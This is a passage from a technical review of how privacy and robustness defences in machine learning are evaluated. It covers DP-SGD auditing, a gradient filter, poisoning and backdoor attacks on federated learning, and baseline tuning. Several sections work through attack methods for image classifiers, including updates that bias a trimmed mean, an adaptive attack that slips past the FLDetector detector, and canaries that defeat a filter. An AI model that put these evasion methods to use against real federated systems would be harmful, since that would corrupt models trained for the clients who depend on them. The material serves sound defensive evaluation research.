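| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

Annamalai and colleagues got these values by simulating the noisy sums of DP-SGD 10 million times per setting, without retraining the language models. In the simulated data, every other record pushes the sum in the opposite direction to the target record. DP has to hold for such data too, so the claims are false, but the simulation doesn't show that a real attacker could learn four times as much from the published models.

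They then audited real networks, and the result depended on the attacker. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST with a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100, an attacker who controlled the target's gradient and one other in each batch reached an ε of 3.55, compared with a worst case of 4.06. An attacker who controlled only the target's gradient stayed below 1, so an audit using only that attacker would have missed the problem. An audit with too few runs can also miss a problem. In a test on CIFAR-10, 1,000 trained models weren't enough to disprove a claimed ε of 1, but 10,000 were.

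The same audit can find programming errors. Some programs cut the data into batches before shuffling, so the same records always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 290 public code files for non-private training, 2.6% of those they counted. With a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured 1.00 for this version and 0.09 for correct shuffling. Only the worst-case attacker could detect the difference. Shuffling within a small buffer also raised the measured ε, from 0.09 to 0.29. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that audits based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on long chains of components, and proposes auditing with some access to the program's internals.

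### A lower audited ε at the same proved ε

Modi and colleagues try to minimise the audited ε by adding a filter to DP-SGD. After each pass over the data, the filter finds the records with the largest gradients in each class, usually five per class, and excludes them from the rest of training. After 100 passes, it has removed 10% of CIFAR-10.

The filter doesn't change the proved ε. A record's score depends only on that record and on the current model, which is already private. If the scores are 9, 7, 4 and 2, dropping the top two leaves 4 and 2. With an added record that scores 8, the filter drops 9 and 8 and leaves 7, 4 and 2. The two filtered datasets still differ by one record, so the usual proof applies to the next step.

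For a proved ε of 10, Modi and colleagues trained 400 models per audit and used the shortcuts that give the highest values:

| Canary | CIFAR-10, without → with filter | MNIST, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | 1.14 → 0.07 | 3.03 → 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 → 0 | 2.45 → 0.69 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data (ClipBKD) | 2.93 → 0 | 3.46 → 0 |

In 24 of 25 comparisons, accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points or less. The exception was Purchase100, a dataset of shopping histories, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at ε = 10.

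Some of the protection is probably real. A record that the program drops early leaves little trace in the final model. In a test without DP noise, the label-only attack that had broken HAMP reached a TPR of 0.95% at 0.1% FPR against the filter, compared with 28.5% against HAMP. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter caught it, on average within the first 17 of 100 passes.

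But canaries are unusual by design, and the filter removes unusual records, so part of the drop comes from removing what the audit measures. With 500 mislabelled canaries, the filter caught about three quarters, and the audit result for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. Modi and colleagues also found no sign that the filter exposes other people's records. However, those records were in every model's training data, and only the canary varied. The test could therefore show whether their losses revealed the canary's presence, but not whether an attacker could tell that those records had been used in training.

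An attacker who controls gradients can make the filter weaken privacy. Modi and colleagues planted 500 canaries with strong gradients in one direction and 600 with weaker gradients in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed only the 500 strong ones, which exposed the other 600. The audited ε for the group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This doesn't contradict the proved ε of 10, which covers a single record. Modi and colleagues consider such an attacker often unrealistic, because whoever trains the model can compute the gradients and keep the intermediate models secret. But in federated learning, a malicious client computes its own gradients and sees the intermediate models.

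The filter also protects people with unusual data partly by excluding that data from training. On a version of MNIST in which 5% of each class had an atypical colour, it removed 21% to 28% of the atypical images and less than 1% of the others. When 0.5% of each class had an atypical colour, it removed all the atypical images.

I think the filter is worth using, since it doesn't weaken the proved privacy guarantee and usually reduces accuracy only a little, but defences shouldn't be ranked by its audited ε. A fair audit would plant canaries that pass the filter and also randomly include or exclude ordinary records. Andrew and colleagues' canary clients have a similar problem if the server uses robust aggregation, because a rule such as Krum would probably discard their random updates. The audit would then give a low ε however much the model leaked about honest clients.

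## Testing defences against poisoned updates

The proofs behind robust aggregation assume that honest clients hold similar data, so the evidence for these defences in federated learning is mostly experimental. Khan and colleagues examined the experiments in 50 defence papers and found six recurring weaknesses. They then re-tested three defences under harder conditions: the trimmed mean; FLDetector, which looks for malicious clients and removes them; and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack.

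| Weakness | Share of papers | Result of a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST | about 30% | the trimmed mean lost under 1% on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Identically distributed data | about 50% | accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| Training with the slow FedSGD | about 40% | an attack cost 15 points with FedSGD and 2 with FedAvg |
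| Simple attacks | about 40% | an attack built for FLDetector kept all malicious clients in training |
| No cross-device test | 76% | the plain mean survived small malicious shares |
| No results per client | 96% | most clients did worse than the global accuracy suggested |

Some of the shares are rough. According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but the appendix lists just six such papers (12%), plus 29 that use MNIST alongside other datasets. It lists one paper with per-client results, which is 2%, not the stated 4%. It also lists 22 papers with identically distributed data and 21 with FedSGD, close to the stated shares.

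### How an attack gets past the trimmed mean

Attackers can bias a trimmed mean even when the server drops their values. Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, each send a value for one weight, and the server drops the two highest and the two lowest. The honest values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7, with a mean of 1.1. Both attackers send 0.5. The server drops their values, as it would if they had sent −1,000, but it also drops 1.5 and 1.7, so the remaining six average 0.93.

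The shift of 0.17 grows with the spread of the honest clients' values. If the values lay twice as far from their mean, the shift would be 0.33. If they lay seven times as far, the result would be −0.07, and the model would move in the wrong direction.

The Stat-Opt attack pushes every weight in the opposite direction to the average honest update. Khan and colleagues ran it against the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients, who knew the aggregation rule and all the honest updates. On MNIST, accuracy with FedAvg fell by less than 1% according to one passage of their paper, and from 98% to 96% according to another. On FEMNIST it fell from 82% to 66%. The loss was largest on CIFAR-10, at up to 50%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with AlexNet, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 42.7%.

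Honest updates on MNIST lie close together, so an attacker who has to stay near them can do little harm. A good MNIST result for the trimmed mean is therefore weak evidence that it will protect a model trained on harder data.

### Two ways to make data uneven

Most experiments divide an ordinary dataset among simulated clients. In a Dirichlet split, a random draw controlled by a parameter α determines how much of each class a client gets. A small α gives most clients only a few classes, and a large α makes clients' data similar. In the other common method, from a 2020 attack paper by Fang and colleagues, the evaluator forms one group of clients per class. A share b of each class goes to that class's group, and the rest is spread over the other groups. With ten classes, b = 10% gives identically distributed data and b = 90% gives very uneven data.

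The two parameters run in opposite directions, which makes papers hard to compare. One common scale is the chance that two random images from the same client show the same class. For a Dirichlet split with K classes, it is on average

(α + 1) / (Kα + 1)

With ten classes, the average chance that two examples from the same client share a label is 55% for a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1, 25% at α = 0.5 and 19% at α = 0.9, compared with 10% for identically distributed data. For the grouped split, it is 81% at b = 90%.

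Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on FashionMNIST with both methods:

| Split | Chance that two images share a class | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, b = 10% | 10% | 89% | 84% |
| Grouped, b = 90% | 81% | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 25% | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 55% | 86% | 59% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 27 points with the most uneven Dirichlet split but by only 9 points with the most uneven grouped split, even though two images from one client are more likely to share a class in the grouped split. Khan and colleagues explain that clients in the same group hold the same mix of classes, so their updates resemble each other. In a Dirichlet split, clients differ in both class mix and dataset size, which makes a malicious update harder to spot. The researchers also found that the Dirichlet split looks more like FEMNIST,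 where each client holds a real person's handwriting. Readers therefore need to know the split method and its parameter, not just that the data was "highly heterogeneous".

Uneven data can also reverse a ranking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, with all clients taking part in every round. One defence was Multi-Krum, which averages the several updates with the best Krum scores instead of choosing one. These are average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over eight model-poisoning attacks:

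| Training algorithm and data | Plain mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, identically distributed | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| FedSGD, Dirichlet α = 0.5 | 51.1% | 46.0% |
| FedOpt, identically distributed | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| FedOpt, Dirichlet α = 0.5 | 56.8% | 71.5% |

With FedSGD, Multi-Krum scored ten points higher than no defence did on even data, but five points lower on uneven data. With FedOpt, which is FedAvg with a separate step size for the server, Multi-Krum scored well above no defence on both.

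### The training algorithm

FedSGD clients send one gradient per round, so training takes many more rounds than with FedAvg, and the attacker can interfere in each one. In the paper that introduced FedRecover, 2,000 rounds of FedSGD on MNIST reached 96% accuracy, which the Stat-Opt attack lowered to 81%. With FedAvg and better-chosen settings, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered that to 96%. A defence evaluated only with FedSGD may get credit for fixing a problem that a better training algorithm would have mostly avoided.

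For backdoors, the effect is often the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found that most data-poisoning attacks were stronger under FedOpt, probably because several local training steps give the attacker time to embed the backdoor. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the distributed backdoor attack's success rate, averaged over all defences, was 54% with FedSGD and 71% with FedOpt. So switching to a faster algorithm can make a test stricter or more lenient, depending on the attack. The sensible choice is the algorithm that the real system would use. This is usually FedAvg, which all 14 federated learning platforms surveyed by Chen and colleagues support.

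### An attack built for the detector

About 40% of the surveyed papers rely on simple attacks, such as random noise, flipped labels or updates with reversed signs. Khan and colleagues recommend stronger tests, using both the best general attacks in the literature and an adaptive attack designed for the defence. The choice of attack can make a large difference to the results. On the most uneven FashionMNIST split, the trimmed mean kept 59% accuracy against Stat-Opt but only 51% against Dyn-Opt. Dyn-Opt starts from the average honest update and adds a harmful change in a direction chosen for the dataset. In every round, it searches for the largest change that gets past the aggregation rule.

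FLDetector shows what an adaptive attack involves. In each round its server predicts every client's update from that client's previous one:

predicted update = previous update + H · (change in the global model)

H approximates the curvature of the loss, so the second term estimates how the gradient should have changed because the model moved. The distance between the predicted and actual updates is the client's suspicion score. The server averages each client's scores over recent rounds, sorts clients into two clusters, removes the cluster with the higher scores and restarts training.

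Khan and colleagues had malicious clients compute the same prediction and send it with a small addition P:

malicious update = previous update + H · (change in the global model) + P

The attacker adds P to its predicted update. P points in a harmful direction, for example opposite to the average honest update, and its length is the average distance between clients' predicted and actual updates. If honest clients are typically 1.0 away from their predictions, the attacker is also 1.0 away and gets an ordinary score. Each prediction starts from the client's own previous update, so the additions can accumulate. After ten rounds, the malicious update could have moved up to ten such steps in the harmful direction without getting a suspicious score in any round.

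Against the adapted attack, FLDetector removed no clients on FEMNIST, so it missed all the malicious ones, whether they made up 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the total, with both FedSGD and FedAvg. However, it had also missed all of them in an earlier FEMNIST test in which Khan and colleagues only added small perturbations to the features or labels. This result therefore doesn't show that adapting the attack caused the failure.

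MNIST and FashionMNIST are better evidence because FLDetector made no errors on either in the perturbation test. Against the adapted attack with FedAvg, it missed every malicious client on both datasets at all four shares of malicious clients. With FedSGD on MNIST and 20% malicious clients, it missed every malicious client and expelled 45% of the honest ones. Of 100 clients, 44 honest and 20 malicious would remain, which raises the malicious share from 20% to 31% and can be worse than having no defence.

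These results show that the attackers stay in training, but not how much harm they do, because Khan and colleagues report detection rates for the adapted attack and not model accuracy. Having to stay close to a prediction may limit the damage an attacker can do, so an evaluator should measure both detection and accuracy.

FLDetector also performs poorly against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against backdoors with 10% malicious clients and random sampling. On CIFAR-10, only 40% of the clients FLDetector flagged were malicious, and it caught 20% of the malicious ones. Both figures were the same for all five attacks, which suggests that its decisions had little to do with the attack. On FEMNIST, about 10.5% of the flagged clients were malicious, hardly better than flagging clients at random. *Tracing Back the Malicious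 Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often fails, and attributes this to uneven client data. Random sampling is another likely cause, because the method needs a recent update from each client. Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device training for this reason.

The share of attackers a defence catches can mislead on its own. BackdoorIndicator, another detector in the tests by Dao and colleagues, caught at least 93% of malicious clients in four of five attacks on CIFAR-10. But at most 14% of the clients it flagged were malicious, and in rounds without any attacker it flagged 99% of honest clients. Multi-Krum looked like the best detector on CIFAR-10, catching about 83% of malicious clients, with about 83% of the clients it flagged being malicious. But the researchers had told it how many malicious clients were in each round,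 which a real server wouldn't know.

Simple attacks belong in the test. Zhang and colleagues found that random noise and reversed signs were among the three most damaging model-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all defences, accuracy was 50% under random noise and 54% under reversed signs, compared with 66% under MinMax, a more sophisticated attack that keeps its updates within the spread of the honest ones. But an attack can rank high on this average by ruining only the weakest defences, and an evaluator wants to know the worst that any attack does to each defence. For some defences, the worst attack will be a simple one that their inventors never tried.

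### Who bears the damage

Global accuracy doesn't show which clients an attack harms. On FEMNIST, the Stat-Opt attack lowered global accuracy under the trimmed mean from 82% to 66%, but most individual clients ended up below 66%.

An imbalanced dataset can also make an attack look mild. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and repeated the Stat-Opt attack on the trimmed mean:

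| | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, overall accuracy | 71% | 43% |
| Imbalanced data, overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced data, average over the ten classes | 52% | 27% |
| Imbalanced data, the large class | 86% | 64% |

The model trained on imbalanced data withstood the attack better in overall accuracy. But the last two rows imply that average accuracy on its nine small classes fell from about 48% to 23%, a loss of more than half, while the large class lost a quarter of its accuracy. In a medical model, the small classes might be rare diseases.

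### Attacks in a realistic setting

Khan and colleagues show how defences can look too strong. Chen and colleagues, however, argue that unrealistic experiments make attacks look too strong. They built a test framework called TFLlib and ran six backdoor attacks in two settings. Both settings had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round and made five passes over their local data.

The practical setting used a Dirichlet split with α = 0.9. Some clients had slower devices and trained for fewer passes, and some updates never reached the server. The ideal setting had identically distributed data, equal devices and reliable connections, except that FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer. Malicious clients made up 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the total. In the practical setting, they were not allowed to see honest clients' updates or scale up their own.

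In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended on the attack and the data. On the hospital records of Texas100, the edge-case attack, which plants its backdoor in rare inputs, still worked consistently, but three others did much worse. On the shopping histories of Purchase100, the distributed backdoor succeeded at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which any operator would notice. The attack did not succeed consistently at higher shares. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

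Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to random participation, since an attacker may wait many rounds for a turn. But they list only differences in data, devices and connections between the two settings, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of random participation from the effects of those differences. The ban on scaling also weakens the model replacement attack, which works by enlarging the attacker's update until it outweighs all the others.

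Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on plain FedAvg without any robust defence, so the results show how dangerous the attacks are to an unprotected system but can't be used to rank defences. They justify this by noting that only three of the 14 platforms in their survey offer robust aggregation. They also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete. They don't state the triggers, the target classes or the share of poisoned data, so readers can't check whether each attack was tuned well.

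Their practical data are also quite even. At α = 0.9, two images from one client share a class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for identically distributed data and 55% in the hardest split used by Khan and colleagues. Without a defence, uneven data can make training erratic and blur a backdoor. With robust aggregation, they probably also help malicious updates pass as honest ones, an effect that experiments without a defence can't detect.

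### Strong methods with realistic means

The two studies are compatible because Khan and colleagues criticise weak attack methods, while Chen and colleagues criticise attackers with unrealistic resources, such as control of a fifth of all phones. Each study partly has the fault that the other points out. In their re-tests, Khan and colleagues mostly assume that 20% of clients are malicious and know every honest update. Chen and colleagues don't adapt their attacks to any defence, since there was none to adapt to.

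A fair test first fixes how many clients the attacker controls, how the server samples clients (discussed in the section on client numbers), what the attacker can see and how long the attacker has to compute an update. Chen and colleagues object to attacks that need the honest updates from the same round, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the server's deadline. The evaluator then designs the strongest possible attack within all these limits, using full knowledge of the defence.

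Adaptive attacks are still possible when the attacker has less information. Dyn-Opt and the attack on FLDetector need the average honest update or the typical prediction error, and an attacker can estimate both. Each malicious client first trains honestly on its own data and shares the result with the others. Ten malicious clients therefore provide ten samples of honest updates per round, but a lone client provides only one and has to rely on earlier rounds. The evaluator should run the attack with these estimates and, separately, with the true values. The difference between the results shows how much a defence depends on the attacker not knowing the true values.

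Shejwalkar and colleagues came close to this combination for untargeted attacks in cross-device training. They adjusted the amount of mislabelled data or the length of the malicious update to get past each aggregation rule. When 1% of clients were malicious, the attacks lowered the accuracy of models with robust aggregation by less than 1% in most settings.

Backdoor attacks do better than untargeted ones. Dao and colleagues tested A3FL, in which malicious clients optimise the trigger pattern on the current global model. These clients made up 10% of the total, took part only when sampled, and knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates. During the last 30 rounds of the attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 97% of test images under the plain mean, 99% under the median, 100% under the trimmed mean and 32% under Krum. These results suggest that a defence could pass a realistic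 untargeted test and still fail against a realistic backdoor, though a 10% share is realistic only for small federations.

The attack's code needs checking too. Dao and colleagues found that most published attacks add the trigger after the program has normalised the image, whereas a real attacker can only change the image before that step. A3FL's original code also allowed pixel values that no real input can have, and the attack became much weaker when they fixed this. In the code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, they found an error that severely weakened DeepSight, one of the defences it was tested against. Errors that favour an attack make defences look worse, but not necessarily by the same amount.

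### Measuring damage against an undefended control

Papers often measure an attack's impact as the accuracy a defended model loses when the attack starts. This measure favours defences that do badly even without an attack. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attackers, the plain mean reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum 46.9%. If an attack lowered Krum to 45%, the measured impact would be only 1.9 points, although the model would be 41.6 points less accurate than the plain mean without attackers.

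Attack impact should therefore be

impact = accuracy of the undefended model without attack − accuracy of the defended model under attack

and the benefit of the defence should be

benefit = accuracy of the defended model under attack − accuracy of the undefended model under attack

If Krum ends at 45% accuracy and the plain mean at 80% under a realistic attack, Krum's benefit is −35 points. The evaluator has to use the strongest available attack against the plain mean as well as against the defence. An attack tuned to evade the trimmed mean is weaker than it needs to be against a server that averages every update, so using it for both would understate the defence's benefit.

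In Zhang and colleagues' averages over eight model-poisoning attacks, six of the 17 defences did worse than the plain mean on MNIST, including Krum and the trimmed mean, and four did worse on CIFAR-10. FLTrust had the best average on both datasets, but it assumes that the server owns a small clean dataset, which most of the other defences do not need. A fair comparison groups such defences separately or gives every defence the same clean data.

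For backdoors, the control is the attack's success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's label. Tests also need a second control, the success rate of the same trigger on an unpoisoned model. Dao and colleagues found that the optimised trigger in the IBA attack had a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update. No aggregation rule can prevent this, because the trigger fools a clean model. A defence that cut IBA's success rate from 100% to 60% might therefore have removed the whole backdoor.

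### Why the last round misleads

Many papers report the backdoor's success rate in the final round, but this rate fluctuates because honest updates partly erase the backdoor between attacks. If one of 100 clients is malicious and ten are chosen at random each round, the attacker takes part in a tenth of the rounds on average and has a 12% chance of missing all of the last 20. The final figure may therefore mainly reflect how recently the attacker took part.

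Chen and colleagues average over the last tenth of training instead. For a run of T rounds with success rate sₜ in round t, they compute the mean and the spread:

mean = average of sₜ over the last 0.1T rounds

spread = √(average of (sₜ − mean)² over the same rounds)

For untargeted attacks, they replace sₜ with the accuracy of a normally trained model in that round minus the accuracy of the poisoned one. They also report the model's ordinary accuracy and its spread, because a backdoor that visibly damages the model is easy to notice. If a backdoor's success alternates between 95% and 5%, the final-round figure depends on when training stops, whereas the mean of 50% and spread of 45 points show that the attack is unreliable.

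The average over the tail isn't enough on its own. Dao and colleagues report the average over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack, the highest rate in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack for which the success rate stays above 50%. These are results for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a different attack, in which all malicious clients take part in one round and scale up their updates:

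| Aggregation rule | Average, last 30 rounds | Highest | Lifespan (rounds) | One-round attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100% | 97 | 0.0% |

The robust learning rate reverses the server's step for weights on which too few clients agree. The backdoor's success rate averaged 11.3% under this defence but reached 100% at some point, and the backdoor survived for 97 rounds after the attack. An operator who released the model at that point would have shipped a working backdoor. The rule also reduced accuracy in a separate test on FEMNIST without any attack, where a model trained from scratch reached 27.9% with it, compared with 74.8% for the plain mean.

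The trimmed mean did worse than no defence while the repeated attack was running, but the model lost the backdoor within 20 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 263 rounds for the plain mean. Which result matters more depends on whether the attacker ever stops. Krum did better than the trimmed mean against the repeated attack but worse against the one-round attack. The scaled updates of the one-round attack are extreme, so the trimmed mean removes them, but they lie close to each other, and Krum selects updates with near neighbours. The repeated attack sends inconspicuous updates that the trimmed mean does not remove. A paper that tested only one of these attacks could rank either rule far above the other.

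## Tuning the baselines and measuring usefulness

A fair comparison also requires every defence to perform at its best. Researchers often tune their new defence carefully but test it against an old or badly tuned version of a rival.

### DP-SGD tuned for accuracy

Aerni and colleagues found this problem in the original evaluations of all five empirical defences that they attacked with canaries. None included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the defences reached 88% to 93%. Such evaluations typically use the original 2016 DP-SGD algorithm without later improvements. They also require DP-SGD, but not the empirical defences, to meet a moderate privacy guarantee, usually ε ≤ 8, which nobody can yet combine with high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

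Aerni and colleagues dropped the requirement for DP-SGD too. They looked for the settings with the smallest ε that still gave 88% accuracy, then pushed the accuracy higher and ran the same kind of canary test:

| Model | Test accuracy | Proved ε | TPR at 0.1% FPR on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | about 3,600 | 2.7% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | – | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 9.5% |
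| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 63.2% |
| Distillation from synthetic data | 91.8% | – | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | – | 52.7% |
| No defence | 94.1% | – | 100% |

At 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best empirical defence. Empirical defences with accuracy similar to the 91% DP-SGD model leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did. However, raising DP-SGD's accuracy by another 0.7 points increased its leakage from 9.5% to 63.2% TPR. SELENA was then both more accurate and less leaky, though both had a TPR above 50%, which is poor protection. An evaluator who compares defences at "about 91%" accuracy could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how the accuracies are rounded.

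The baseline's accuracy came from known techniques. Group normalisation rescales the network's internal values separately for each image, whereas batch normalisation mixes the images in a batch, which makes it impossible to bound one image's influence. Augmentation multiplicity averages the gradients of several altered copies of an image (eight here) before clipping, so the image still contributes only one clipped gradient. The final model was a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out noise without weakening the privacy guarantee.

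### Is a huge ε worth anything?

An ε of 3,600 gives no useful privacy guarantee, and better accounting would not change that. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that with M shuffled batches per pass over the data, the noise multiplier must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or a worst-case attacker who sees every noisy update will have a TPR well above the FPR. The medium-accuracy model had about 24 batches per pass, so it needed a noise multiplier of at least 0.40, but it used 0.2. After one pass, the best such attacker would have a TPR at least 42 percentage points above the FPR, and the training took 200 passes.

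Aerni and colleagues accept this and treat DP-SGD as one more empirical defence. They see no reason to hold it to a stricter standard than its rivals, which have no guarantee either. They compare this to cryptography, where engineers rely on ciphers such as AES because known attacks fail, even though slower schemes with security proofs exist.

The reply is convincing for the attacker they tested, who sees only the finished model. In federated learning, clients and the server see the model after every round, so a small amount of noise may protect much less. In the audit by Andrew and colleagues, clipping without noise seemed fairly private against an attacker with only the final model but gave almost no protection against one who saw every round. The low-noise baseline still belongs in a federated comparison, but it may not win by the same margin.

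### What newer methods add

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, re-examined the techniques behind the strong baseline. An earlier study had combined them with larger batches and rescaled weights, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7%. Mokhtari and colleagues added the techniques one by one at ε = 3 on two medical datasets and measured the AUC for telling patients with a disease from those without it.

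For a small network on EyePACS, a set of retina photographs, normalisation raised the AUC from 57.1% to 66.4%, and none of the other techniques added more than 0.3 points. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the full sequence of techniques raised the AUC from 79.2% to 82.2%. Using several altered copies of each image mostly helped on the X-rays but not on the retina photographs. Settings copied from CIFAR-10 therefore do not give a tuned baseline for hospital data.

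A new optimiser may add little in a controlled comparison. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) tests every method with the same network, data processing and privacy accountant. Its new optimiser slightly beats DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 when ε is above 1 but does worse under the strictest privacy budget.

Larger gains often have another explanation, such as a difference in what the methods protect. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. But, as the paper acknowledges, the new method protects only the images, while DP-SGD also protects their labels, which in a hospital may be patients' diagnoses.

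*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) compares a new method, TP-TopK, with published results on CIFAR-10. TP-TopK is 4 to 10 points more accurate than the basic DP-SGD entry but only 0.5 to 1.4 points more accurate than the best rival in the table. The paper calls this comparison contextual rather than controlled because the methods differ in network, optimiser and accountant. Quoting only the lead over DP-SGD would greatly exaggerate TP-TopK's advantage over existing methods.

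### The baseline nobody ran

Sometimes the obvious alternative is missing. To repair a poisoned model, FedRecover's server keeps every update from the original training, removes the clients it has identified as malicious and replays the training without them. To save communication, it estimates most of the honest updates from the stored ones. Clients compute exact updates only in the first T_w rounds, in every T_c-th round after that and in the last T_f rounds:

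exact rounds = T_w + (T − T_w − T_f)/T_c + T_f

With T = 200 total rounds, T_w = 20, T_c = 10 and T_f = 2, that is 20 + 17.8 + 2 ≈ 40 rounds.

Khan and colleagues compared FedRecover with the simplest alternative, discarding the model and using the same 40 rounds to train a new one with the honest clients. Retraining reached about 80% accuracy and FedRecover about 76%. On MNIST and FashionMNIST with FedAvg, the two did equally well. Both methods require knowing which clients to exclude, so neither had an information advantage. FedRecover also needed about 200 GB of storage for the updates from one long MNIST run.

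Khan and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the four-point gap is approximate. But even a tie would count against FedRecover, because it needs extra storage and computation. Every comparison should include the alternative that takes the fewest resources, such as retraining, plain averaging, clipping without noise or stopping earlier.

### Equal tuning effort

A method can look better than another just because it was tuned more. Suppose two methods are identical, and their accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 random settings is on average 4.5 points above the mean, the best of ten is 3.1 points above it, and a single setting is at the mean. A researcher who tries 50 settings for one method and one for the other would therefore report, on average, a gain of 4.5 points that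 doesn't exist.

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, measured such effects in federated learning. They compared seven ways of combining clients' updates to train models that predict deaths in hospital, without privacy noise or attackers. They used two federations, one of 12 care units in a Boston hospital and the other of 49 American hospitals. SCAFFOLD, which corrects each client's training steps for their drift towards that client's own data, was the most accurate method in both.

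They had tried up to 14 configurations for SCAFFOLD, including its learning rate, but only one for FedAvg. They therefore added a control that tuned FedAvg's learning rate over the same values, which closed about two fifths of the gap in AUC. SCAFFOLD's best learning rate was a hundred times larger for the 49 hospitals than for the care units, and tuning raised its AUC there by 0.023 over the default settings, while the gap between the best and worst of the seven methods was only 0.009.

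Robust aggregation rules have settings too. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) compares the trimmed mean and Krum with a new rule that needs no such settings. The experiments use 20 clients and vary the malicious share from 0% to 40%, but keep the trimmed mean at β = 0.4 throughout. The server therefore drops the eight highest and eight lowest values of every weight, even when all 20 clients are honest. This is defensible, since a real server doesn't know the malicious share, but the table should also show the trimmed mean with the best β for each share, so that readers can tell how much of the difference comes from the cautious setting.

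*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) follows a better procedure. It runs a grid search for every aggregation rule that has settings to tune, using a separate tenth of the data for validation. Bulyan, an older rule, was sensitive to the number of updates it keeps as candidates, so a default value could have made it look weak.

The honest clients' settings also affect the result. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* notes that in the published evaluation of the A3FL backdoor, the honest clients' learning rate drops sharply just as the attack begins. Smaller honest updates probably erase less of the backdoor, which would make the attack look stronger and the defences weaker.

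Equal effort means giving each method the same number of tuning trials, over ranges wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge. The baseline's published settings should be one of the trials but not the only one. Khan and colleagues had to raise FedRecover's published learning rate on FashionMNIST tenfold to reach the reported accuracy.

The evaluator should also fix the number of rounds, the clients per round and the local passes over the data, and count the computation each method uses. The 88% DP-SGD baseline made 200 passes with eight copies of each image, or 1,600 gradients per image, compared with 200 for the undefended model. The 91% version needed only 16 passes with eight copies, or 128 gradients per image. If a method needs more rounds or computation, as private training often does, the evaluator should give the other methods the same amount or plot accuracy against rounds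 or computation.

### Choosing the round without the test data

Settings and stopping points have to come from validation data, and the test data should be used only for the final measurement. Otherwise the reported accuracy is the highest of many attempts on the same test. Tertulino and colleagues found that one of nine earlier clinical studies had picked its best round on the test data. Another used the federated models from the last round but the centralised model from its best round.

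The choice of which round to report can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. For the care units, FedAvg peaked after about seven of 50 rounds and then got worse. Reporting the last round instead of the best validation round lowered its AUC by 0.084, more than four times the gap of 0.019 between the best and worst methods. For the 49 hospitals, the effect was negligible. A fair comparison must use the same rule for choosing the round for every method, and the privacy attack must target the same saved model whose accuracy is reported. A paper that reported accuracy from round 50 and leakage from round 7, for example, would combine the advantages of two different models.

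Khan and colleagues pool validation data from all clients, which is easy in a simulation. In a real federation, the clients would have to send validation scores or summaries of them, ideally through secure aggregation. Under DP, sending these uses some of the privacy budget, as tuning does.

### Seeds and spread

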